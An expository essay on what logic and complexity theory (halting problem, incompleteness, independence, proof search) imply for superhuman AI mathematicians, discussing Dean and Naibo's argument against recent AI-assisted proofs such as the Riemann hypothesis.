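# Logical and complexity-theoretic limits on what superhuman AI mathematicians can resolve

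## The question, and the logic and computing needed to follow it

Mathematical logic and the theory of computation include theorems about what nobody can prove or compute. Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved the first of them in the 1930s, and complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory computations need, have since added others. For most of that time the theorems had little bearing on mathematicians' daily work, because mathematicians usually ran out of ideas well before they reached these limits. Artificial intelligence makes the theorems more relevant in practice. If AI systems become far better at mathematics than any person, what will they still be unable to settle?

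People mean various things by a superhuman AI mathematician. Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, reported a talk by the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora, who expects systems that never tire, learn from proofs that a program has marked right or wrong, and perhaps one day pose the questions too. Two properties matter for the limits discussed here: the system finds proofs better than all human mathematicians do, and it is a physical computer running an algorithm with finite time, memory and energy. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimated that each result OpenAI released in October 2026 took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars, and a budget a million times larger would still be finite.

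By early December 2026, AI systems, some working alone and some with mathematicians, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) called the best of these systems superhuman at such work. They still fail on most of the hard problems they try. OpenAI's model got full or partial results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 it attempted.

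### Theories, proofs and checkers

A formal theory is a list of axioms and inference rules precise enough for a computer to check whether a given text is a proof. A tiny one will do as an example. Write 0 for zero and S for "the next number after", so that S0 is one and SS0 is two, and take two axioms for addition:

1. x + 0 = x
2. x + Sy = S(x + y)

The rules of inference allow us to substitute numbers for variables and to replace equals by equals. To prove that one plus one is two, we substitute S0 for x and 0 for y in axiom 2, which gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0). Axiom 1 gives S0 + 0 = S0. Replacing S0 + 0 with S0 in the first equation gives S0 + S0 = SS0. Checking the proof doesn't require understanding what a number is. A checker compares each line with the axioms and the lines above it, and rejects the text if no rule permits the line.

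This little theory proves every correct sum of two particular numbers, but it neither proves nor refutes the general law x + y = y + x. It can't refute the law because both its axioms and the law are true of the ordinary numbers. It can't prove the law because there are structures, containing extra objects besides the ordinary numbers, in which both axioms hold and the law fails. Logicians call a statement that a theory neither proves nor refutes *independent* of that theory. Independence is relative to a theory. If we add the principle of mathematical induction to this one, the law becomes a theorem.

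The standard theory for mathematics as a whole is ZFC, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice. Its one basic notion is membership in a set, and nearly all mathematics can be built from that. Zero is the empty set, one is the set whose only member is zero, two is the set containing zero and one, and so on up to the objects of modern geometry and analysis. In *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) take the view that ZFC, perhaps with a few extra axioms about very large infinite sets, is more than enough for the core of mathematics.

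Hardly anyone writes out proofs in ZFC. Mathematicians who want a complete formal proof mostly use Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Lean's logic differs from ZFC in form and is slightly stronger, but this seldom matters in practice. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he uses Lean mainly for Mathlib, its large library of verified mathematics. A small component of Lean called the kernel checks every proof. Because the kernel could have a bug, its developers advise users to also run a proof through several independently written checkers, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*.

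A proof checker verifies the proof, but not whether the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has written something false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the text as a well-formed statement, and only an attempt to prove it would fail. The exact formal statement of what a proof is meant to establish is its *specification*, which can be long. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026, the crucial definitions alone run to about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them.

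### Machines and the cost of computing

Turing's model of a computer has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. To add one to a number written as a row of strokes, a Turing machine needs two rules: on a stroke, move right; on a blank, write a stroke and stop. If the second rule were "on a blank, move right", the machine would run for ever. With enough tape and time, Turing machines can compute whatever an ordinary computer can. Dean and Naibo point out that they can also compute whatever a much broader class of devices can, roughly those whose parts act only on their neighbours and have a bounded number of possible states. A neural network running on chips is such a device, so no AI system on present hardware can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot, however the system was trained.

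Some problems can be solved in principle but would take too long in practice, so complexity theorists also count steps. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. Testing whether a number is prime is in P. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, do some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47, 58 and 66 add up to 120? Checking the solution 23, 31 and 66 takes two additions. Finding it by brute force means trying up to 64 selections, but a list of 100 numbers has about 10³⁰ selections, and a machine trying a billion billion of them each second would need about 40,000 years. There are cleverer methods, but no known method is fast on every list when the numbers have many digits.

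Whether P and NP are the same class is the most famous open question in computer science. Most specialists expect them to differ. The question was still open when *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) described Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP and long regarded as a warm-up for it.

### Three forms of statement

Logicians sort statements about whole numbers by their form, and the form determines what a search could ever show.

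A Σ1 ("sigma-one") statement is a claim that some number, or some finite list of numbers, has a property that a program can check. For example, it is a Σ1 statement that x² = 61y² + 1 has a solution in positive whole numbers. A search that tries y = 1, 2, 3 and so on finds no solution until y = 226,153,980, with x = 1,766,319,049, but a line of arithmetic then confirms it. Every true Σ1 statement can be proved this way, by giving the numbers and carrying out the check. If the statement is false, the search never ends. "ZFC proves this theorem" is also a Σ1 statement, because a proof is a text that a program can check.

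A Π1 ("pi-one") statement has the form "every number has property P", where a program can check P for any given number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form because a program can try all the pairs for any one even number. A single failure would refute the conjecture, but a proof has to cover infinitely many cases, so checking them one by one can never prove it. According to 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version in September 2026, in which each of the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors (as 8 does, being 2 × 2 × 2). Goldbach's own conjecture remained open.

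The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Equivalently, for every number N there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Statements of the form "for every number there is another such that a checkable relation holds" are called Π2 statements. A search can neither prove nor refute this one. Finding a pair beyond one N leaves larger values of N unchecked, and finding none for a long time proves nothing, because the next pair may lie just ahead. Progress has come through theorems about gaps wider than 2. Zhang Yitang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and others soon reduced that figure to 246. 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026) reports that it then fell within a week, to 240 by the mathematician Julia Stadlmann, to 212 by Axiom's system and to 186 by GPT-6.

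### A whole problem and one instance of it

Many of the best-known impossibility theorems concern all instances of a problem together. In 1900 David Hilbert called for a method that would determine, for any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Julia Robinson and Hilary Putnam (*The Code of Mathematics*, 2018). A yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers every instance correctly. Hilbert's problem is undecidable, and so is Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given machine will ever stop on a given input.

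It makes no sense to call a single question undecidable in this way, because undecidability needs infinitely many instances. Poonen (2012) explains why in *Undecidable problems*. Consider two programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no". For any single yes-or-no question, one of the two is a correct algorithm, even if nobody knows which. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) shows that the argument extends to any finite number of questions. A hundred yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and some program prints the correct set.

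So Matiyasevich's theorem does not show that any particular equation is beyond us. His methods allow one to rewrite Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that a certain very complicated equation has no solution, and Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved the theorem in the 1990s. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model has since formalised a complete proof in Lean. The same caution applies to claims about how much computation a problem needs. Complexity theorists mostly study *worst-case hardness*, the difficulty of a problem's hardest instances, from which we may learn little about the instance we want to solve.

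Undecidable problems and independent statements are nevertheless connected. Suppose a theory proved only truths about equations and settled whether each one has an integer solution. A program could then take any equation and go through all possible texts, checking each, until it found a proof that the equation has a solution or that it has none. That program would be the algorithm that Matiyasevich showed cannot exist. A theory that proves only truths about equations must therefore leave some of them unsettled, though this argument does not show which ones.

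It is unclear whether the questions mathematicians care about are among the hard instances. Dean and Naibo raise this as a serious objection to their own case that finding proofs is inherently difficult. Mathematicians do not choose their conjectures at random, so these could be easier or harder than most statements. Special cases are often easier. For example, the Lucas–Lehmer test quickly determines whether a number of the form 2ᵐ − 1 is prime, but it does not work for numbers in general.

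### Four ways for a question to resist

The axioms may not settle a question. The usual example, which *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (2022) also uses, is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. If ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes this hypothesis, so even a more skilled mathematician could not settle it from ZFC alone. A mathematician can add an axiom that settles it, but then has to give reasons for believing that axiom.

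A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to write down. Dean and Naibo mention a construction by Rohit Parikh that produces statements for which the theory has a short proof that a proof exists, although every actual proof is astronomically long. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so neither a person nor a computer could write out a proof of 10¹⁰⁰ lines. Like independence, proof length is relative to the axioms. It also depends on the *proof system*, a fixed format for proofs with an efficient checker, and the same theorem can have a short proof in one system and only long ones in another. Parikh's statements are also contrived, and nobody had wondered about them before he constructed them.

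Even a short proof may take too much computation to find. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of a thousand symbols, and a proof may be among them. Checking a proof takes far less computation. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and one independent checker finished checking it in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). No one searches for proofs by trying every text, but whether a cleverer method always makes the search feasible is closely related to P versus NP. In its general form, this limit therefore rests on a *hardness assumption*, an unproved statement that a problem has no fast algorithm.

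These are limits on any reasoner, human or artificial, who works from the given axioms or with the given resources. The remaining kind of resistance limits only particular methods. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no construction with straightedge and compass divides every angle into three equal parts. A construction attributed to Archimedes, some two thousand years older, does it with a straightedge that has two marks on it. Complexity theorists would now call Wantzel's result a *barrier theorem*, a proof that a specified family of methods cannot settle a given question. There are several such theorems about P versus NP. They are useful to a system whose advantage over us would lie partly in having new ideas, because they identify methods that will not work.

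We can't tell just by looking at an open problem which kind of difficulty it presents, and failed attempts are poor evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an unsuccessful attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved a little over three months later.

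## Provability has no general algorithm, and what that says about single problems

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The usual modern proof takes any program proposed for this task and constructs a case that it gets wrong.

A program is a text, so one program can take another's text as its input, or even its own. Suppose H is a program that, given the text of any program and an input for it, is supposed to print "stops" or "runs for ever". We use H to build a second program, D. Given the text of a program p, D works as follows:

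1. It runs H on the question of whether p stops when p's own text is the input.
2. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops.

Now suppose D is given its own text. If H prints "stops" for this case, D loops, so H is wrong. If H prints "runs forever", D stops, and H is wrong again. Therefore, no program is right in every case.

Suppose instead that H never prints a wrong answer but sometimes runs forever without printing one. We have just seen that either answer about D running on its own text would be wrong, so H prints neither. D then waits forever for H's answer, so it never stops. Anyone who knows that H makes no mistakes therefore knows a correct answer that H never prints. We could add this answer to H as a special case, but the improved program has its own D, about which it prints no answer.

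### Listing theorems and deciding them

In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the *Entscheidungsproblem* ("decision problem") the main problem of mathematical logic. It asks for an algorithm that determines whether a given statement follows from given axioms. Dean and Naibo recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* that Heinrich Behmann, who had introduced the term in 1921, compared the search for such an algorithm to the quest for the philosopher's stone and thought that success would turn mathematics into "one enormous triviality". Church and Turing each proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists.

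We can derive a version of their result from the halting problem. Some theories, such as ZFC, can describe the steps of a Turing machine. If a machine stops, such a theory proves that it stops, because we can turn the complete record of the run into a proof. If we also assume that the theory never proves that a machine stops when it really runs forever, then a machine stops exactly when "this machine stops" is a theorem. An algorithm that decided which statements are theorems would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

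A program can nevertheless list all the theorems, by checking every possible text in order of length and printing the last line of each one that is a proof. To find out whether a statement is a theorem, we can run the program and wait for the statement to appear, but if it is not a theorem we will wait forever. No algorithm can calculate from the statement how long we need to wait, because we could then stop at that point and conclude that an unlisted statement has no proof, which would give us a general algorithm for provability.

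Provability is also at least as hard as every other problem whose "yes" answers a search can confirm. Dean and Naibo use this fact to answer people who point to AI's success at board games or translation. A method for deciding provability would also solve the halting problem and Hilbert's problem about equations, whereas a program that plays Go well presumably solves no such problem.

### An argument that open questions will stay hard

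Dean and Naibo, who are philosophers of mathematics, turned these theorems into what they call the basic argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. The difficulty of finding proofs is approximately the difficulty of deciding, for any statement whatever, whether it follows from the axioms.
3. For a wide range of theories, deciding this has high computational complexity.
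4. If a problem has high computational complexity, it is inherently difficult to solve in general on any hardware that we can build and use.
5. Therefore advances in computing, including AI, will not change the fact that significant open questions are inherently difficult to settle.

Few people would dispute that mathematicians want proofs, but the claim about how to measure the difficulty needs more defence. One objection is that mathematicians care about what is true, not merely what follows from a list of axioms. Dean and Naibo reply that deciding truth is typically even harder. Another objection is that mathematicians write informal proofs. The reply is that finding the idea usually takes more effort than formalising it afterwards, so the formal measure is roughly right.

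Church and Turing's theorem supports the claim that any theory covering both addition and multiplication of whole numbers has high complexity. AI chips that do many calculations at once don't remove this difficulty, because an actual chip does only a fixed number at once, while the number of cases to search grows without limit as statements get longer.

Michael Rabin had made much the same argument in a 1974 address, *Theoretical Impediments to Artificial Intelligence*. He and Michael Fischer had recently shown that even for arithmetic without multiplication, where an algorithm can decide provability, every such algorithm is impractically slow on some statements. Rabin suggested that general theorem provers would run into this problem "very often, perhaps even almost always", and with rather short statements. This was a conjecture, since his theorem with Fischer guarantees only that such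 statements exist, not that they are common.

Dean and Naibo also examined three open questions that computers had helped to settle. In the first, from the 1930s, Herbert Robbins asked whether three short axioms are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Steve Winker showed that they are if one can derive from them that some elements x and y exist for which "x or y" equals x. In 1996 William McCune's theorem prover found two suitable expressions and a 13-line derivation. The successful run took eight days and over 2.6 million attempts at rewriting terms.

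The second question was whether we can colour the numbers 1 to n red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. Marijn Heule and colleagues showed in 2016 that we can for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825. Their proof is more than 200 terabytes long. In the third case, published in 2024, a language model generated short programs for building large sets of points in which no three are evenly spaced. After about 2.5 million rounds of generating and testing, one program produced a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid, where the previous record was 496.

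All three projects generated candidates and tested them with little guidance from the mathematics of the problem, an approach Dean and Naibo call brute force. All three also established Σ1 statements, which a search can confirm by finding an example. In their later summary, Dean and Naibo wrote that as far as they knew, no automated method had settled a significant open question of Π1 form or higher. They did not find this surprising, because no number of successful checks proves a statement about every number.

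But a machine can also search for a proof of a Π1 statement, and the claim that such a proof exists is a Σ1 statement. Dean and Naibo acknowledged this and accepted that an automated system might one day settle a famous question this way, though in 2024 they thought this might be a long way off.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line in the complex plane with real part 1/2 (*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives a short account). *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains what this means for primes. If each whole number x above 1 were prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others, we could calculate the expected number of primes up to n. The hypothesis means that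 the true number differs from this by little more than √n. Up to a million, for example, we would expect about 78,627 primes. There are 78,498, so the difference is 129, while √n is 1,000.

Zeros in the complex plane do not look like a matter of checking whole numbers one at a time. Turing showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π2 statement, and Georg Kreisel improved this to Π1 in the 1950s. Jeffrey Lagarias later found a particularly simple version. Write σ(n) for the sum of all the divisors of n, and Hₙ for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n from 1 upwards,

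σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ).

For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. If the hypothesis were false, the left-hand side would be larger for some n, and a program that tried more and more values of n, to more and more decimal places, would eventually find such an n. This makes the statement Π1.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports Alpöge's timeline, which begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. A week before the release, forecasters still expected a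 proof around 2035. Aaronson notes that AI had by then proved a partial result, that no non-trivial zero is more than 3/8 away from the critical line.

The proof develops an idea of Sergei Stepanov's. Mathematicians had long known how to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The task is to show that certain equations do not have too many solutions. Stepanov's method constructs an auxiliary function that is zero several times at every solution, in the sense that x³ is zero three times at x = 0. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

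This is hard to do for whole numbers, because we detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge describes instead using a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of an extra repetition. To handle a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a first look suggested the argument draws on the full power of the modern Langlands program, a network of deep links between number theory and the study of symmetry.

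Alpöge released only the Lean code. Aaronson pointed out that bugs in Lean's kernel had previously allowed proofs of 0 = 1, though he bet that this proof would stand. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. They put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recompiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no hidden assumptions.

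People trust the proof much more than they understand it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the version in ordinary language runs to some 60,000 pages and that Alpöge chose not to publish it. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. The original formal proof was long largely because nobody had tried to shorten it. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

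The hypothesis was a significant open question by any standard, and it is Π1. The search for a proof relied on an analogy with another part of mathematics and on theory specific to the problem, so it was not brute force in Dean and Naibo's sense. Dean and Naibo had listed analogies and borrowed concepts among the methods people have used to solve such problems, and had thought automated systems were far from being able to reproduce them. Because Alpöge took part in the work, the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone. But the basic argument is about how much AI can reduce the difficulty of such questions, and here a mathematician using AI took about six weeks to settle a question that had been open for 167 years.

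### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI showed that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the answers the official problem statement allows. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents found the solution in about 88 hours, then spent another 17 formalising and checking it in Lean.

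Credit for the idea is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had already used AI to prove a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Rumours about their work prompted OpenAI's attempt. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work, and that Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the system.

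In November Buckmaster and Alpöge, again with heavy use of AI, proved that a flow can break down with no outside force. Tao says they used a strategy that experts had expected, which is to compute an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. This is closer to the pattern that Dean and Naibo described, because one can search for an approximate solution and then check it. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore the clearer counterexample to Dean and Naibo's observations.

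### Where the argument goes wrong

Church and Turing's theorem and Rabin and Fischer's theorem are about the difficulty of deciding provability for all statements, and they don't measure the difficulty of the statements that mathematicians actually ask about. As with Hilbert's problem about equations, undecidability does not put any particular case out of reach. Church and Turing's theorem is compatible with every question on mathematicians' lists having a proof that a good enough system would find within a week.

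Dean and Naibo saw this gap. They wanted a theory of "natural case complexity", which would measure the difficulty of the questions that people are likely to pose. Rabin had wanted one too, as they noted, but nobody had developed one. Their 2024 paper said that the complexity of provability "accurately" measures the difficulty of finding proofs, while their summary said only that it approximates that difficulty. The final version, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2025), still held that the limitative theorems show proof discovery to be inherently difficult. In the summary, Dean and Naibo also said that their argument would become obsolete if enough automated successes convinced us that the cases we care about are within reach. They wrote all of this before the proofs of 2026, and promised a sequel on more recent systems.

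Those proofs do not show that every question people care about is within reach. Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture and P versus NP were still open in early December 2026, and some of them may be very hard. But we cannot tell which from the basic argument, and it would have applied equally to the Riemann hypothesis a month before it was proved.

The questions people pose might be easier than arbitrary statements, plausibly because mathematicians usually arrive at a conjecture from existing theory and so have related results to work from, which a statement picked at random lacks. The Riemann hypothesis had an analogue with several known proofs, and one of them suggested the method. Similar gaps between theory and practice are common in computing. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) said that AI and other advances had already brought most of the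 good things that would follow if P equalled NP.

The argument still shows that no system can settle every question. Let H be an AI mathematician that answers questions about whether programs stop, and announces an answer only when it has a correct proof. We can build D from H as before, and D running on its own text will never stop, but H will never announce this. However, D contains a complete copy of H, so if H is a large neural network, the question it cannot answer takes billions of numbers to write down. Nobody had any reason to ask that question before we built D. The argument does not rule out H settling every conjecture that mathematicians have ever published.

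### A claimed blind spot for AI systems

Buono (2026) argues for a similar limit in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, claiming that every consistent and sufficiently expressive finite system of rules has at least one theorem about its own limits that it cannot produce by itself. Buono applies this "blind spot" to AI systems, including a fixed language model combined with a formal verifier.

The published proof has two serious faults. It treats derivability as decidable because a program can list all the derivations. But if a statement has not yet appeared on the list, we can never conclude from the list alone that it won't appear later. Church and Turing's theorem shows that no program can decide derivability in the expressive systems the paper covers.

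Buono also argues that a system cannot state facts about its own rules, because its rules act on terms and not on themselves. The example is a system with two rules for simplifying sums, neither of which applies to a + b when a and b are symbols that do not appear in the rules. The paper is right that this system cannot express the fact that neither rule applies. But a system that can do arithmetic can represent its own rules as numbers, as the paper later does, and then prove this fact by comparing a + b with each rule.

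Buono mentions the standard route through Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which does show that every consistent system of this kind leaves some statement unsettled. A language model that relies on a fixed verifier has the same limit, since it can establish only what the verifier's axioms prove. But as with D, the argument constructs a statement from the particular system and doesn't show what the system can do with other statements. A language model working with Alpöge and a formal verifier produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

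## Statements that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two incompleteness theorems. In their modern form, both apply to any formal theory T that includes the basic arithmetic of whole numbers:

1. If T is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then some statement about whole numbers is independent of T.
2. If T is consistent and can also carry out ordinary proofs by induction, then T does not prove that T is consistent.

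If ZFC is consistent, there are statements of arithmetic that it neither proves nor refutes. The same is true of any consistent theory formed by adding axioms to ZFC, provided a program can recognise the added axioms. A mathematician who works from a fixed set of such axioms, however able, will therefore leave some questions of arithmetic unsettled. Gödel's incompleteness theorems don't establish whether anyone would otherwise have asked those questions.

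### How the proof works

Gödel assigned a number to every text, which turns claims about proofs into claims about whole numbers. A program can check whether p is the number of a proof in T of the statement numbered s, and T can prove the result of any such check. Gödel also needed a statement that refers to itself. In 2003 Aaronson, in *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?*, illustrated the trick with the instruction "Print the following twice, the second time in quotes", followed by a copy of that instruction in quotation marks. Anyone who obeys it prints the whole text again. In a similar way, Gödel constructed a statement G that is equivalent to "no number is the number of a proof of G in T". The argument then has three steps:

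1. Suppose T proves G. Then some number p is the number of that proof, and T can check this, so T also proves that G has a proof. This contradicts G, so T is inconsistent.
2. If T is consistent, it therefore does not prove G. So no number is the number of a proof of G, which means that G is true.
3. Suppose T refutes G. Then T proves that some number is the number of a proof of G, although for each particular number it can prove the opposite.

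A consistent theory can have the defect described in step 3, so Gödel had to assume that T does not. In 1936 Barkley Rosser removed this assumption by using a slightly different statement R, equivalent to "for every proof of R there is a proof of the negation of R with a smaller number".

The second theorem follows because the reasoning in steps 1 and 2 can be formalized in T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

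If ZFC is consistent, adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" to it produces no contradiction. The new theory proves that some number X encodes a ZFC proof that 0 = 1. Aaronson asks how big X is. The theory proves that X is greater than a billion, and greater than any other specific number we name. In structures that satisfy these axioms, X is an extra object larger than every ordinary number.

Anyone who trusts the axioms of ZFC already believes that ZFC is consistent. A person or an AI system can add this belief as an axiom, but the enlarged theory does not prove its own consistency.

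Such statements can look like ordinary mathematics. Golshani (2026), in *A true Π⁰₁ sentence independence of PA*, gives one about tiles. It starts from a machine that stops exactly when Rosser's statement for ZFC is false. Robert Berger showed in 1966 how to turn a machine into a finite set of tile shapes that can cover the infinite plane exactly when the machine never stops. Rachel Greenfeld and Terence Tao reduced the number of tiles to two, but used a finite stack of planes instead of a single plane. Golshani replaces "the tiles cover everything" with "for every n, the tiles cover a square region of size n", which is a Π1 statement because there are only finitely many arrangements to try for each n. AI sketched one of the proofs. The statement is about geometry, but the tiles encode a search for proofs in ZFC, and it is hard to see how anyone studying tilings would have come across them.

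### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis is about the sizes of infinite sets, not about proofs or programs. Two infinite sets have the same size if we can pair off their members with none left over. Set theorists write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next size up, then ℵ₂, and so on. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis is his conjecture that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers.

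Gödel showed in the late 1930s that ZFC, if consistent, cannot refute the continuum hypothesis. He built a collection of sets in stages, adding at each stage only the sets that a formula defines from those already there. The resulting collection, L, is an *inner model*, meaning that it lies inside the universe of all sets and satisfies all the axioms of ZFC. The continuum hypothesis also holds in L, because L contains so few sets of whole numbers. If ZFC refuted the hypothesis, it would be false in L as well as true there, and ZFC would be inconsistent.

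In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis either. His method, *forcing*, enlarges a structure instead of shrinking it. Starting with a countable structure M that satisfies ZFC, we add ℵ₂ new real numbers, each an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. A *condition* fixes finitely many digits of finitely many of these sequences. We then choose an endless series of conditions, each extending the last, that together meet every requirement that M can describe and no condition can rule out. One such requirement is that two given sequences differ somewhere. Because a condition fixes only finitely many digits, we can always extend it to make the two sequences differ at a later position, so all the new sequences are distinct.

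There are then at least ℵ₂ real numbers, unless the additions also include a one-to-one pairing between sets that had different sizes in M. Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Big Finitistic Dimensions of Formal Power Series Rings*, give the standard argument that no such pairing is added. Any uncountable collection of conditions contains two that do not conflict, which is enough to ensure that sets of different sizes in M still have different sizes after the additions. By varying the number of new sequences, one can make the number of real numbers ℵ₂, ℵ₃ or any later ℵ with a finite index.

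The textbook version assumes that a suitable countable M exists, which is stronger than assuming that ZFC is consistent. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes a version that avoids this assumption by converting any ZFC proof of the continuum hypothesis into a ZFC proof of a contradiction.

Zhang and Xia studied a question in algebra about how a kind of dimension, which measures complexity, can change when we pass from a ring (a system of objects that we can add and multiply) to the ring of its power series. For a class known as perfect rings, they found that the answer depends on how many real numbers there are, which ZFC does not settle. An example in which the new dimension is 3 exists if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true, an example with dimension 4 exists if and only if there are at most ℵ₂ real numbers, and so on.

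### Two theorems that Peano arithmetic does not prove

Peano arithmetic, or PA, consists of the principle of induction and the rules for adding and multiplying whole numbers. It is much weaker than ZFC, but it can prove most theorems about whole numbers taught in a first course.

Reuben Goodstein's theorem of 1944 is an exception. It concerns sequences that start with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1. The second step writes the result in powers of 3, replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 4 = 2², the first step gives 3³ − 1 = 26, and the next terms are 41, 60 and 83. Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. For the sequence that starts from 4, the number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

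The proof replaces the base at each stage with ω, an infinite number larger than every whole number. The terms 4, 26, 41, 60 and 83 then become

ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω²·2 + ω·2 and ω²·2 + ω + 5.

Changing the base doesn't affect these infinite numbers, called ordinals, and subtracting 1 makes them smaller. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so the original sequence must reach 0.

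In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Peano arithmetic (PA) does not prove Goodstein's theorem. The theorem is a Π2 statement, which says that for every starting number m there is a number of steps n after which the sequence is at 0. PA proves a statement of this form only if n can be bounded by a function of m that PA proves is defined everywhere. The number of steps in Goodstein's sequences grows faster than any such function. For any single starting number, PA does prove that the sequence reaches 0, because the completed calculation is a proof.

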